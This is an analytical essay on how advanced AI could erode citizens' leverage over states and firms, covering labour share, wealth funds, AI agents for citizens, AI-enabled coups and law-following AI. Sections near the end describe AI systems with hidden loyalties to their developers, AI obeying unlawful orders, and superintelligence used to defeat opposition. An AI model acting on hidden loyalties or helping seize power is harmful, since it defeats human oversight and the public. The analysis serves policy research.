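Goldstein and Salib argue that if one private company owned all the AI, it would be politically easy for a democracy to expropriate the company and share out the proceeds, because voters would far outnumber the owners. Others expect the company to have the advantage. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns of "unprecedented leverage over the state" for a handful of firms, and Carvalho imagines AI companies cutting off a whole country, which would resemble a national strike. Goldstein and Salib's reply also undermines the idea that the state would depend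 on owners, because officials who can take over an enormous company against its owners' wishes can take small shareholders' stakes too.

Goldstein and Salib are more convincing about customers. If the state gives people half of the national income to spend, companies will have a strong reason to make what people want to buy, even if AI does all the work. The closed economy that Drago and Laine describe, in which companies trade mostly with one another, requires these transfers to be small.

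Oil states offer some evidence for each side. Norway was an established democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine themselves cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that countries with relatively high levels of democracy avoided the damage. That is encouraging for democracies now developing AI. But Norway is an easy test because its government still needs people. Its soldiers, police and tax inspectors are human, and about 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil.

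Among dictatorships, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison this is, argue that a credible threat of revolt pushed Oman's ruler to build a welfare state. (*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax AI before they lose their reasons to do so, and supports this by listing Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. The mortality figures make that hard to believe.)

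Oil money seems to have done the least harm where people could vote or where rulers feared an uprising. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that fear, because a state with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could spot and defeat nearly any uprising. No oil state has had that power, so we can't tell from oil states whether voting alone would limit the harm.

### Do votes work without strikes?

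Much of Goldstein and Salib's reply relies on voters. They argue that people do not want to starve, so they would vote for redistribution, and that the demand would come from a majority instead of a poor minority. This is persuasive as long as politicians who lose elections leave office. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* traces citizens' power to the many ways they have gained to hurt rulers by refusing to cooperate. Elections depend on that power too, because a president who lost and refused to leave would need officials to keep working, soldiers to obey and taxpayers to pay.

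Suppose that a defeated president would gain 100 by holding on to power and lose 200 if the attempt failed. (These numbers are invented.) If there is an even chance that officials and soldiers will refuse to cooperate, holding on is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50,

and the president leaves. If machines do most of their work and the chance of an effective refusal drops to one in ten, it is worth

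0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70.

The votes were the same both times.

Goldstein and Salib concede that elites would have no special incentive to redistribute if the risk of revolution fell to zero, but they doubt that it will fall that far. Technology might put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary people, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested, and leaders would have more to fear than they do now. The AI agents that guard a regime might also have their own goals and want a share of the wealth.

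Most people would rightly be wary of living under either safeguard. Weapons that let anyone threaten the government would also let anyone threaten their neighbours, and would give the government a strong excuse for surveillance. AI guards with their own goals would protect the public only if those goals happened to match the public's, and a ruler who had solved alignment would have obedient guards instead.

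Better reasons for hope are that rival parties, companies and countries may each control strong AI, and that people may still hold some posts where refusing to cooperate matters. A majority could also use its votes while it can still go on strike. But in their argument about redistribution, Goldstein and Salib assume that elections will still constrain rulers, which Garfinkel, Drago and Laine doubt.

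### Would people still earn a living?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that human work loses nearly all its value. Goldstein and Salib complain that writers on disempowerment pass over the economics, which is less simple than that. Someone who is worse than AI at every job may still find work through what economists call comparative advantage, because AI can do only so much at once.

Suppose an AI system running on one chip can spend an hour either on drug research worth $1,000 or on preparing 20 sets of accounts. A person can prepare one set of accounts in an hour and can't do drug research. Each set of accounts takes the AI three minutes, in which it could have done $50 worth of research. A company whose chips are all busy would therefore pay a person up to $50 an hour to do accounts, even though the AI is 20 times as fast. If the AI gets better at research but not at accounts,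 so that an hour of its research is worth $2,000, the company would pay the person up to $100 an hour.

This works only while chips are scarce and there is plenty of valuable work for them. Suppose instead that anyone can rent another chip for $2 an hour. A set of accounts then costs a twentieth of that, or 10 cents, and nobody will pay a person more to do them. People could still find jobs at that rate, but they could not live on the pay.

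Even a good wage might not cover the necessities. A worker who earns $50 an hour makes $400 in an eight-hour day, which is comfortable if food, heating and rent cost $100 a day. But AI companies also need land and energy, and if they bid up prices until the same necessities cost $500, the worker cannot get by. Goldstein and Salib accept this exception, citing the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Wages tend to rise with better AI, but the effect reverses if the scarce resources that limit AI are also ones people need to stay alive.

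Korinek and Suh have modelled what happens to wages as machines take over increasingly complex tasks. In the results Dorrell quotes, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. They collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and machines reach it. They can also collapse sooner if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many workers for the available equipment. *Gradual Disempowerment* presents a simplified version of the model in which wages grow at first and then crash before machines can do everything. Rising wages would therefore offer little reassurance, since they can also precede a crash.

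Customers may also want humans to do some jobs, however capable AI becomes. Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London, gives artists, teachers and psychologists as examples, and thinks we may feel a moral obligation to keep people involved in medicine and politics. He accepts that these attitudes could change as AI improves. Goldstein and Salib point out that the preference for human work might grow as people get richer, and that the sectors where people keep an advantage could make up a growing share of the economy.

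Comparative advantage could keep people on a decent wage long after it had stopped giving them much leverage over employers or the state, though. When air traffic controllers strike today, planes stay on the ground because nobody can replace them. But if the accountant in the example, who earns $45 an hour, goes on strike, the company can move a chip from research to accounts at a cost of $50 an hour, so the strike costs it only $5 an hour.

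### The labour share in 2026

Kulveit and colleagues suggest labour's share of income as one measure for tracking disempowerment, and wrote that in the United States it had stayed near 60% for over a century. Other official measures have recently dropped to record lows. Workers' pay and benefits fell from a peak of about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970 to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, in the Hindustan Times. In annual figures going back to 1929, the share has never been below half, but it probably will be for 2026. A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics series fell from 53.7% to 52.9% between the first and second quarters, as Daily Sabah reported in *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026).

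Extending these trends gives very different results depending on the pace assumed. Labour's share of income would reach zero in about 330 years at the average pace since 1970, while the Bureau's measure would reach zero in less than 17 years at the pace of that one quarter.

AI may explain only a small part of the fall in workers' share of income so far. The decline began in the 1970s and sped up in the 2000s, as companies moved work abroad, unions shrank, computing got cheaper and a few very productive firms captured more of the market. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the growing gap between pay and profits largely predate the AI boom.

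Not all the money that workers miss out on goes to shareholders. The economist Ray Perryman explains in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026) that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income goes on replacing worn-out equipment. Computers and software need replacing quickly, so a boom in building data centres can lower labour's share even if nobody loses a job. After adjusting for this and for taxes, Perryman still finds that the share going to profits, interest and rents rose from about 17% in 2000 to 22.6%.

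These figures do not yet show that people have lost political power. Companies still need workers, to whom they pay around half of the country's income. The government needs them too, since taxes on employment made up about 67% of US government revenue in 2024, by Dorrell's figures. Voters can also still punish politicians if labour's share of income shrinks. Anger about the cost of living helped the Democrats to big wins in the November 2026 midterms, and Jason Draho of the bank UBS expects politics to limit how much further labour's share can fall. A clearer warning would be a steep drop in the share of public revenue from people's work, or a large strike that caused no disruption.

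## What could give people leverage without jobs?

If machines did nearly all the work, people would need another source of income, so many proposals begin with money: cash for everyone, taxes on AI profits, or a public fund that owns part of the AI companies. Others would keep people useful for longer, shield them from interference, or give each person an AI agent to argue their case. Some of these proposals would make people better off without giving them any leverage over those in power.

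### Payments that a government can stop

Suppose a state taxes its AI companies and pays every adult $20,000 a year. Someone who lives on this payment has no work to withhold, unlike a nurse who earns a salary. But the government can withhold the payment, and people who need it for rent may stay away from a protest if they fear being cut off. The payment could therefore even give the government leverage over them.

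Money people have already received is harder to use against them than money they have yet to receive. They can save it, hire a lawyer, fund an opposition party or boycott a company that needs their business. But to be sure of next year's payment, they need a court that can order it and officials who will obey the court.

Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. A formula in state law set the amount until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the dividend had to compete with other spending in the annual budget. Lawmakers have negotiated the amount ever since, according to Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The 2024 payment was $1,702, including the energy rebate. For 2025, the governor proposed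 about $3,900 and lawmakers approved $1,000, which KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) describes as the smallest dividend in the state's history after inflation.

Voters seem to have some influence over the size of Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend. Lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). In 2026, another election year, nearly 600,000 people were due the same $1,000 as in 2025, plus a one-off $200 for energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

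The fund could afford larger dividends. It held $91.9 billion in 2026, or over $150,000 per recipient, and sent the state $3.8 billion, according to figures in Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The $1,000 dividends took about a sixth of that transfer. The rest funds the state government and makes up most of its general-purpose revenue. When war with Iran pushed up oil revenue in 2026, lawmakers put $128 million of the windfall into the energy payments, $115 million into schools and $341 million into reserves, as KYUK's *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (2026) reported. A record 12 schools had closed that year. Alaskans get roughly the dividend their elected politicians choose. That is reasonable while elections work, but it would do little to help Alaskans if elections stopped working.

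Alaska's fund is safer than its dividend because the state constitution bars lawmakers from spending the principal. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* suggests protecting the payments too, through a wealth fund that must pay a set percentage directly to citizens or a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs. Either could have prevented Alaska's dividend cuts, as long as the state's politicians still obeyed its judges.

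Norway's oil fund pays citizens no dividend. It holds over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). Parliament aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year through the ordinary budget, or nearly $12,000 per citizen. Norwegians can vote on how to spend that money, but they cannot withdraw or sell a share. Both funds show that elected governments can manage a large fund responsibly for decades, at least while those governments still need their people.

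### Who votes the shares?

AI companies have begun to propose funds of their own. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents ideas that the company calls early and exploratory, including a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI did not specify how to finance the fund, as The Decoder noted, though it also suggested higher taxes on large capital gains and on lasting profits from AI. In July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

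*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. A 5% annual dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. That is about what Alaska's annual dividend pays each resident, and far too little to replace a wage. At the same dividend rate, a 5% stake in these companies would pay each American roughly $100.

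Sanders also wants the fund to use its voting shares to block decisions that would hurt the public. A seven-member commission would cast those votes, not citizens themselves. The president would nominate its members from names that Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them. That might restrain the companies while the parties compete. But a president who already dominated Congress could fill the commission with allies and gain half the votes in the country's most important firms.

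A government that owns shares in AI companies also has a conflict of interest when it regulates them. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this problem with Altman's idea. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* makes a similar point about taxpayers, whose payments would depend on the success of companies that displace their jobs. If a safety rule halved the value of the fund, the dividend would eventually halve too, so voters might oppose the rule. Zuckerman suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

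Governments already own parts of AI companies, but public ownership gives people about as much control over AI as they already have over their government. Canada is investing up to C$1.6 billion in the AI developer Cohere, and its AI minister told BetaKit that this buys Canadians "a seat at the table" (*Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*). Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund is keeping 51% of the AI company Humain, while the state oil company Aramco takes the other 49% (Daily Sabah, *Saudi Aramco takes 49% stake in state-backed AI company Humain*). Saudi citizens have no national elections through which to influence either owner.

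Giving shares directly to individuals would avoid some of this. A government can shrink a dividend in one budget vote, but to take back shares it would have to expropriate millions of people. But poor shareholders may sell. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs amid very high inflation, and by the end of the decade a few businessmen owned much of the country's industry, partly through separate deals with the government. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also stop people from using their shares in an emergency. Even people who kept their shares would have less leverage than workers who can strike.

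Computing power raises the same problem. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier suggests giving everyone a basic allowance of computing credits. If people can redeem the credits only at somebody else's data centre, the allowance is a transfer in kind that the data centre's operator or the government can cancel. A chip in someone's house is harder to take away, but it costs more to use, because a chip in a data centre can serve many customers at once while one at home sits idle most of the day.

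### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Drago and Laine do not expect redistribution or better institutions to last on their own, because the intelligence curse would weaken the reasons to maintain them. They propose three steps: avert AI disasters, diffuse AI, and democratise institutions. They argue that democratic institutions will be more stable if powerful people still need the public, so AI should spread widely in forms that make people more productive. But widely available AI also helps terrorists and hackers, and a disaster would give governments a reason to seize control of the technology, so defences have to come first.

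Drago and Laine want a government programme to build defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. Laboratories would screen orders for synthetic DNA, cities would test sewage for new pathogens, and ultraviolet light in ventilation systems would kill germs. AI would help rewrite old, insecure software. Drago and Laine reject locking down the leading AI laboratories under one authority, because that authority would control most of the economy once AI did the work.

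This part of the plan draws on d/acc, an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, which protect against engineered viruses as well as natural ones. In an essay for No Set Gauge, Laine explains that Buterin deliberately keeps the "d" ambiguous, so it can also mean decentralisation or democracy. Defensive measures do not always serve those other aims. For example, Drago and Laine would make suppliers of dangerous biological materials check and record their customers, which is a sensible defence but gives the authorities another register of what citizens buy.

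Defences give people no leverage by themselves, though they remove one excuse for emergency powers. They also have to reach everyone who is exposed. A secure replacement doesn't protect a small hospital running twenty-year-old software until somebody installs it, and an attacker needs only one hospital that still runs the old software. If AI spreads faster than the defences do, the plan could cause the disaster and the crackdown it is meant to prevent.

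The second part, diffusion, tries to prolong the leverage people have now by keeping their work valuable. Drago and Laine want companies to build tools that a person directs, in place of agents that do the whole job alone. In 2025 they hoped this period would last for years. They calculated from METR's data that AI would take almost seven years to manage month-long software tasks four times out of five. In November 2026 METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. A working month is about 170 hours, which is less than three doublings away:

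log₂(170 / 27) × 3.6 ≈ 9.6 months.

The comparison is rough, because a 50% success rate is easier to reach than an 80% one, and METR's tasks have answers that are easy to check. Still, several years of extra time now looks optimistic, at least for software.

Competition would also push companies to automate, and Drago and Laine accept that fully automated agents may win in the long run. They think a delay is still worthwhile, because more people could build skills, savings and businesses of their own, and voters would have longer to react. They also point out that a chief executive can be useful even when someone else in the company is better at each part of the job.

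One proposal is to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so that people stay in charge. Such a ban might keep human directors in their seats indefinitely, but they could still lose their influence. If a director questioned the AI's advice, shareholders could appoint another person who signed whatever it recommended.

Drago and Laine imagine that each person would eventually have an AI agent closely matched to their judgement and tastes. The agent would earn money for its owner, and the state would tax the owner's income as it does now. This would make the state depend on its citizens again if the agents needed their owners' guidance. If an agent earned just as much without that guidance, its owner would have nothing to withhold, and the arrangement would last only as long as the law protected it.

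The third part, democratising, covers familiar reforms such as limits on campaign money and stronger anti-corruption laws. It also includes faster courts and legislatures, because otherwise a president whose staff is mostly AI could make hard-to-reverse changes long before a judge reviewed the case. AI might help the public keep up by tracking which companies lobbied for a bill and what they got changed.

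### Encryption, private AI and local knowledge

Laine's essay calls for "technologies of liberalism", meaning tools that help people keep a sphere of their own that others cannot enter. Most technology increases somebody's power to reshape the world, and Laine worries that AI will increase that power much faster than it helps anyone resist it.

Encryption is his best example, because it favours the defender so heavily. Each binary digit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try. A key of 128 digits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a trillion every second would need roughly 10¹⁹ years to try them all, while the owner of the key can unlock the message in a fraction of a second. (Attackers usually look for a flaw in the method or the software instead, and quantum computers could break some methods now in use.)

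Encryption lets people withhold information. But as one reader of Laine's essay objected, a government can still ban encryption, seize a phone, or threaten its owner into giving up the password. Privacy makes a strike easier to plan, but it doesn't make the strike more damaging.

Laine accepts that AI is hard to decentralise because it needs so much expensive central infrastructure. He proposes letting people run private AI inside those facilities, using cryptography and special hardware to stop the operator from reading what they do and to let them verify this. The operator would be unable to read a dissident's notes, but it could still close the dissident's account, on its own initiative or under government pressure. Someone who has downloaded an openly released model can keep running it without permission, though only as well as their own hardware allows. Drago and Laine hope good chips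 will become cheap enough for every home to have them, as happened with computers.

Local knowledge comes closer to giving people real leverage. A plumber who has worked in one town for thirty years knows which streets have bad pipes and which repairs tend to fail. If the plumber trains a model on records of that work and keeps them private, a large AI company cannot easily copy the result. Laine thinks much of the economy runs on knowledge like this, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because his company, Workshop Labs, is trying to build AI around such knowledge. An employer may own the records, however. The advantage also lasts only while the knowledge stays scarce, and a company that has recorded thousands of repairs with AI cameras and robots may no longer need the plumber's records. Laine himself says this depends on the big laboratories not collecting data too successfully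 or too quickly.

He acknowledges a tension in his programme between making people self-sufficient and making others depend on them. A household with solar panels, a battery and its own AI is harder to bully, because nobody can cut off its power. But rulers lose nothing by ignoring a household that doesn't supply them with anything. The same reader argued that defensive technology cannot solve this, because weak people need some way to threaten the strong, and that AI weapons would favour whoever was already stronger.

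### AI agents that act for citizens

People often fail to use the leverage they have because organising takes too much time. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could save most of that time. His proposal builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts by private bargains if bargaining took little time or money.

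Suppose a delivery company can save $8 by sending a truck through a residential street, and each of the 40 households on it would put up with the fumes for 10 cents. The households want $4 in total, so a $6 payment would leave everyone better off. Nobody makes this deal today, because negotiating with 40 households would cost far more than $8. If AI agents could negotiate for almost nothing, the company would pay and send the truck through. If one household had a child with asthma and wanted $10, the company would send the truck another way.

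In one of Krier's examples, 10,000 residents face a factory that wants to pollute more. Their AI agents could immediately agree on a joint price and bargain like a union. The residents can withhold their consent, but it is worth money only if the law entitles them to clean air. Krier accepts that a political process has to set such starting rights, and that a poor farmer might sell his cheaply because he needs cash. He suggests free basic agents for people who cannot afford good ones.

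To stop one neighbour from holding out for a very high price, Krier would have the agents combine everyone's minimum price into a single offer. He argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating their minimum, because everyone would receive the same amount. But if every household must agree, the household that asks for the most sets the price and may gain by asking for more.

A bargain with a government is harder to enforce than one with a trucking company, because no court can compel a government that controls the courts. Krier acknowledges that a sovereign can always go back on its word, but he argues that public records of every deal would make theft more embarrassing and that automated audits could expose corruption. Those measures help if voters, judges or officials can still punish the wrongdoing they reveal.

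People would also have to trust their agents. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", such as developers and advertisers, whose interests an agent may serve alongside its user's. A shopping agent might favour sellers who pay its maker, and a political agent could slant the news in a similar way. Krier expects users to abandon disloyal agents for better ones, but they would first have to notice the disloyalty. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of such agents, suggests that much will depend on whether agents work within one company's platform or across several.

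Outside markets, an AI agent could help people follow their own long-term goals, filter their news, warn them of manipulation, or block surveillance and hacking. It could also advocate for them, for instance by helping someone answer a powerful opponent's baseless lawsuit or by representing a community group that has no staff to send to a hearing. These uses would strengthen rights that people already have, so they would be worth much less in a country where judges no longer listened to people or their agents.

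Much of this remains a plan. In Britain, Obadia (2026) set out a public research programme on agents that negotiate and verify agreements for people. But AI has already done well at the more modest task of helping people find common ground on political questions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on an AI mediator with 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted a statement meant to win broad support, then revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to converge. The result also held in an online citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population. No government was bound to act on what participants agreed.

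Letting AI agents make the decision would be riskier than letting them do the drafting. People who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they can see how it came about and challenge the count. They can watch volunteers count paper ballots, but hardly anyone could check how millions of AI agents had reached a compromise. Citizens who never argue with one another may also lose the habit of considering other people's interests, even if their agents take those interests fully into account.

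## Could a few people use AI to seize power?

Public funds, private AI and AI agents that bargain for citizens all depend on a government that obeys its courts and leaves office when it loses an election. Anyone who seized power could cancel all three. So far, seizing power has required the help of many people, any of whom could refuse. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers, a plotter would no longer need their help.

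### Why coups have needed so many people

In March 1920 rebel troops marched into Berlin, drove out Germany's elected government and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off water, power and trains. He gave up after four days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them moved slowly and avoided fighting the crowd outside, so enough legislators got in to vote against the decree. It lasted about six hours.

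Some invented numbers show why the size of a plot matters. Suppose a coup needs 50 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that all 50 go along with it is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

If machines did the work of 45 of them, only five people would have to agree, and the chance would be

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

Officers watch one another and want to end up on the winning side, so one public refusal can bring down a plot, while an early success can win over those who are hesitating. A force of obedient machines would make an early success more likely.

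The law supports some of these refusals. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and that civil servants have a right to refuse them, although its limits are unclear. Officials can also resist without openly refusing. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that officials would probably question a legally doubtful order for mass surveillance and be slow to carry it out.

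Researchers have some of this power too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. If AI had been doing the work, Google would have had few staff to object.

### Three ways AI could help a small group

The report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three risk factors, one of which is AI that is loyal to individual leaders. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI built to follow any order that leader gave. The leader could do this openly, because each replacement could look like an ordinary efficiency measure. Davidson points out that a gun fires at whoever it is aimed at, so leaders may expect the same obedience from military AI.

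AI could also have hidden loyalties. A system might appear to serve its customers while secretly serving somebody else, such as the head of the company that built it. Plotters would not need public office to attempt this. If the army and the ministries all used AI from one developer, a few people there could gain influence over all of them. A system with a hidden loyalty could even pass it on to later systems that it helped to build.

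The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A group whose AI was far more capable than anyone else's would have something like a huge staff of experts that nobody else could hire. Developers can have good reasons to restrict access. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June the company announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Davidson thinks developers may also hold back their best systems to save computing power for building even better ones. A few hundred or a few thousand people might then control AI that the rest of society barely knows about.

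### Would superintelligence bring dictatorship by default?

Dickens goes further in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, arguing that superintelligence would probably produce a dictatorship even if it is aligned and a democracy builds it.

1. Liberal democracy relies on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage.
2. Whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition.
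3. If alignment works, a superintelligence does what its controllers want, and by default they will be a small group. The most advanced systems need supercomputers, and developers have strong reasons to keep control of them.
4. Everyone else then keeps their rights and votes only for as long as that group allows it. Dickens calls this a de facto global dictatorship.

Dickens imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president sends troops to capture the data centres, the superintelligence defeats them. If Congress orders DARPA to hand over control, DARPA refuses, and Congress has even fewer ways to enforce its order than the president.

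One reader objected that DARPA would probably hand over control of the superintelligence voluntarily, or that the government would step in earlier. The reader added that Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, didn't take over the country. Oppenheimer is a poor comparison, because he had no aircraft or crews and could not have run a government with a bomb. The rest of the objection is more plausible, but it only changes who holds the power. If the president takes control of the superintelligence, Congress and the courts are no better off than if DARPA had kept it. The reader also noted that more than 95% of people are not American and would have no say either way.

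Does it matter if the controllers are decent people who leave elections alone? Life could go on much as before, perhaps for decades. The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that AI which always does what its operators want stays dangerous for as long as it exists, because good operators can change their minds and worse ones can replace them. If the chance of a disastrous abuse were 1% a year, to pick a number, the chance of at least one in a century would be

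1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This makes the fourth step fairly convincing, as long as the second and third hold. Dickens allows two exceptions to the third step. AI might improve slowly while many people share control of it, or the superintelligence might protect liberal democracy and refuse orders to violate people's liberties.

### How big a lead would it take?

The second step requires someone to get very far ahead of everyone else, which Goldstein and Salib doubt would happen. They were replying to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who argued in 2022 that AGI could preserve one set of values indefinitely if a "dominant institution" had uncontested military and economic power. Goldstein and Salib write that no institution in history has been that dominant. They see no obvious path to such an institution if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, where elections, separated powers and individual rights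 help to prevent one. They also cannot see why groups with different values would agree to create one.

The reply works less well against Dickens. In Dickens's example, the head of the project doesn't ask for anyone's agreement, and elections and separated powers restrain a ruler only if people are willing and able to enforce them. The historical record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody in the past had AI that could do research or fight.

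A coup also requires much less power than world domination. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s, though it has never matched the United States in military power. A group that can defeat the national army and police is dangerous enough for a country's own citizens, and many groups have done so without AI.

How far ahead could one developer get? Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI takes over AI research, and that this makes progress ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has had six months at the new pace, which is worth

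0.5 × 10 = 5

years at the old one. Davidson considers a speed-up of roughly this size possible, and puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion" within five years at about 50%. He adds that outsiders might not notice, because they can see a new data centre going up but can't see a better algorithm.

Five years might not be long enough to defeat an army, even though AI can advance a lot in that time. A superintelligence would at first run in data centers, and soldiers could cut their power. Its controllers would need time to acquire weapons, robots or human allies, or to persuade the people around them not to interfere. Dickens doesn't discuss this in detail, and refers instead to arguments that a misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity. Those arguments may be right, but the conclusion that dictatorship is the "strong default" depends on a lead large and long enough to turn into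 physical power, and nobody has shown that such a lead is likely.

### Losing power while elections continue

Hadshar also worries about a slower process that needs no robot army. In the interview with Qureshi, she describes an America that still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI from big technology companies, which favours people who approve of what those companies do. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete over who will pay voters the most, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe, including whether AI systems deserve rights.

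Hadshar expects several processes to reinforce one another. People who have lost economic leverage find it harder to resist, and people who depend on biased AI for news may not realise there is anything to resist. Both effects make deliberate power grabs easier.

Hadshar accepts that the strongest argument against her view is that nearly everyone, including most of today's elites and every AI company that is not in the lead, would lose if a few people seized power, so they would have good reason to stop it. She replies that events may move too fast, that people may mistake a permanent shift of power for ordinary corruption, and that a war or mass unemployment could distract them. Many elites might also be making so much money from their investments that they see no reason to complain.

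Her account of how candidates get chosen is less convincing. American voters pick most nominees in primary elections, and they have sometimes picked people whom party leaders opposed. So controlling the party machinery would not be enough, and the companies would also have to influence what voters want.

Elections that have little effect on who governs can also become competitive again. One party governed Mexico for 71 years while holding regular elections, and for much of that time each president in effect chose the next. But the elections gave opponents something to organise around, and the party lost the presidency in 2000. This is a reason to keep holding elections even when they seem to change little, although Mexico's rulers did not have AI that could do everyone's work.

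### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If soldiers protect democracy by refusing illegal orders, one safeguard is to build AI that refuses them too. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the term "law-following AI" for an agent that serves its user loyally but will not break the law for them. Its opposite, an "AI henchman", obeys the law only when breaking it would get its user into trouble.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, compare human and AI commandos using an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court, in which a president orders navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, whereas AI commandos would have no prison sentence to fear. Suing the government afterwards often fails, because the law gives officials and the state broad immunity.

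Today's AI can read statutes and court rulings directly, so programmers don't have to translate each law into code first, as lawyers used to assume. O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties but no rights, and require developers to design them to obey the law. They compare this with company law, under which states grant charters only for lawful purposes and can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law.

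O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could refuse to fund government AI that hasn't passed a test of whether it follows the law. They consider the test essential for AI used in surveillance, prosecution, policing and prisons, but unnecessary for AI that designs leaflets for national parks. They have no strong opinion on how to regulate AI that private companies use, because the police and the courts can deal with private lawbreakers. This leaves a serious gap in protection against coups, because if a company's leaders used AI to take over the state, they would control the police and the courts.

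Someone also has to decide what the law is. South Korea's constitutional court ruled against Yoon's decree four months after he issued it, but AI soldiers would have had to decide that night. They would be no safeguard if they accepted the president's reading of the law, but if they relied on their own, they would be acting as a court that nobody appointed. They could wait for a judge before doing anything hard to reverse, but then a president facing a real emergency would have to wait too. A related question that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list as unresolved is whether such a requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

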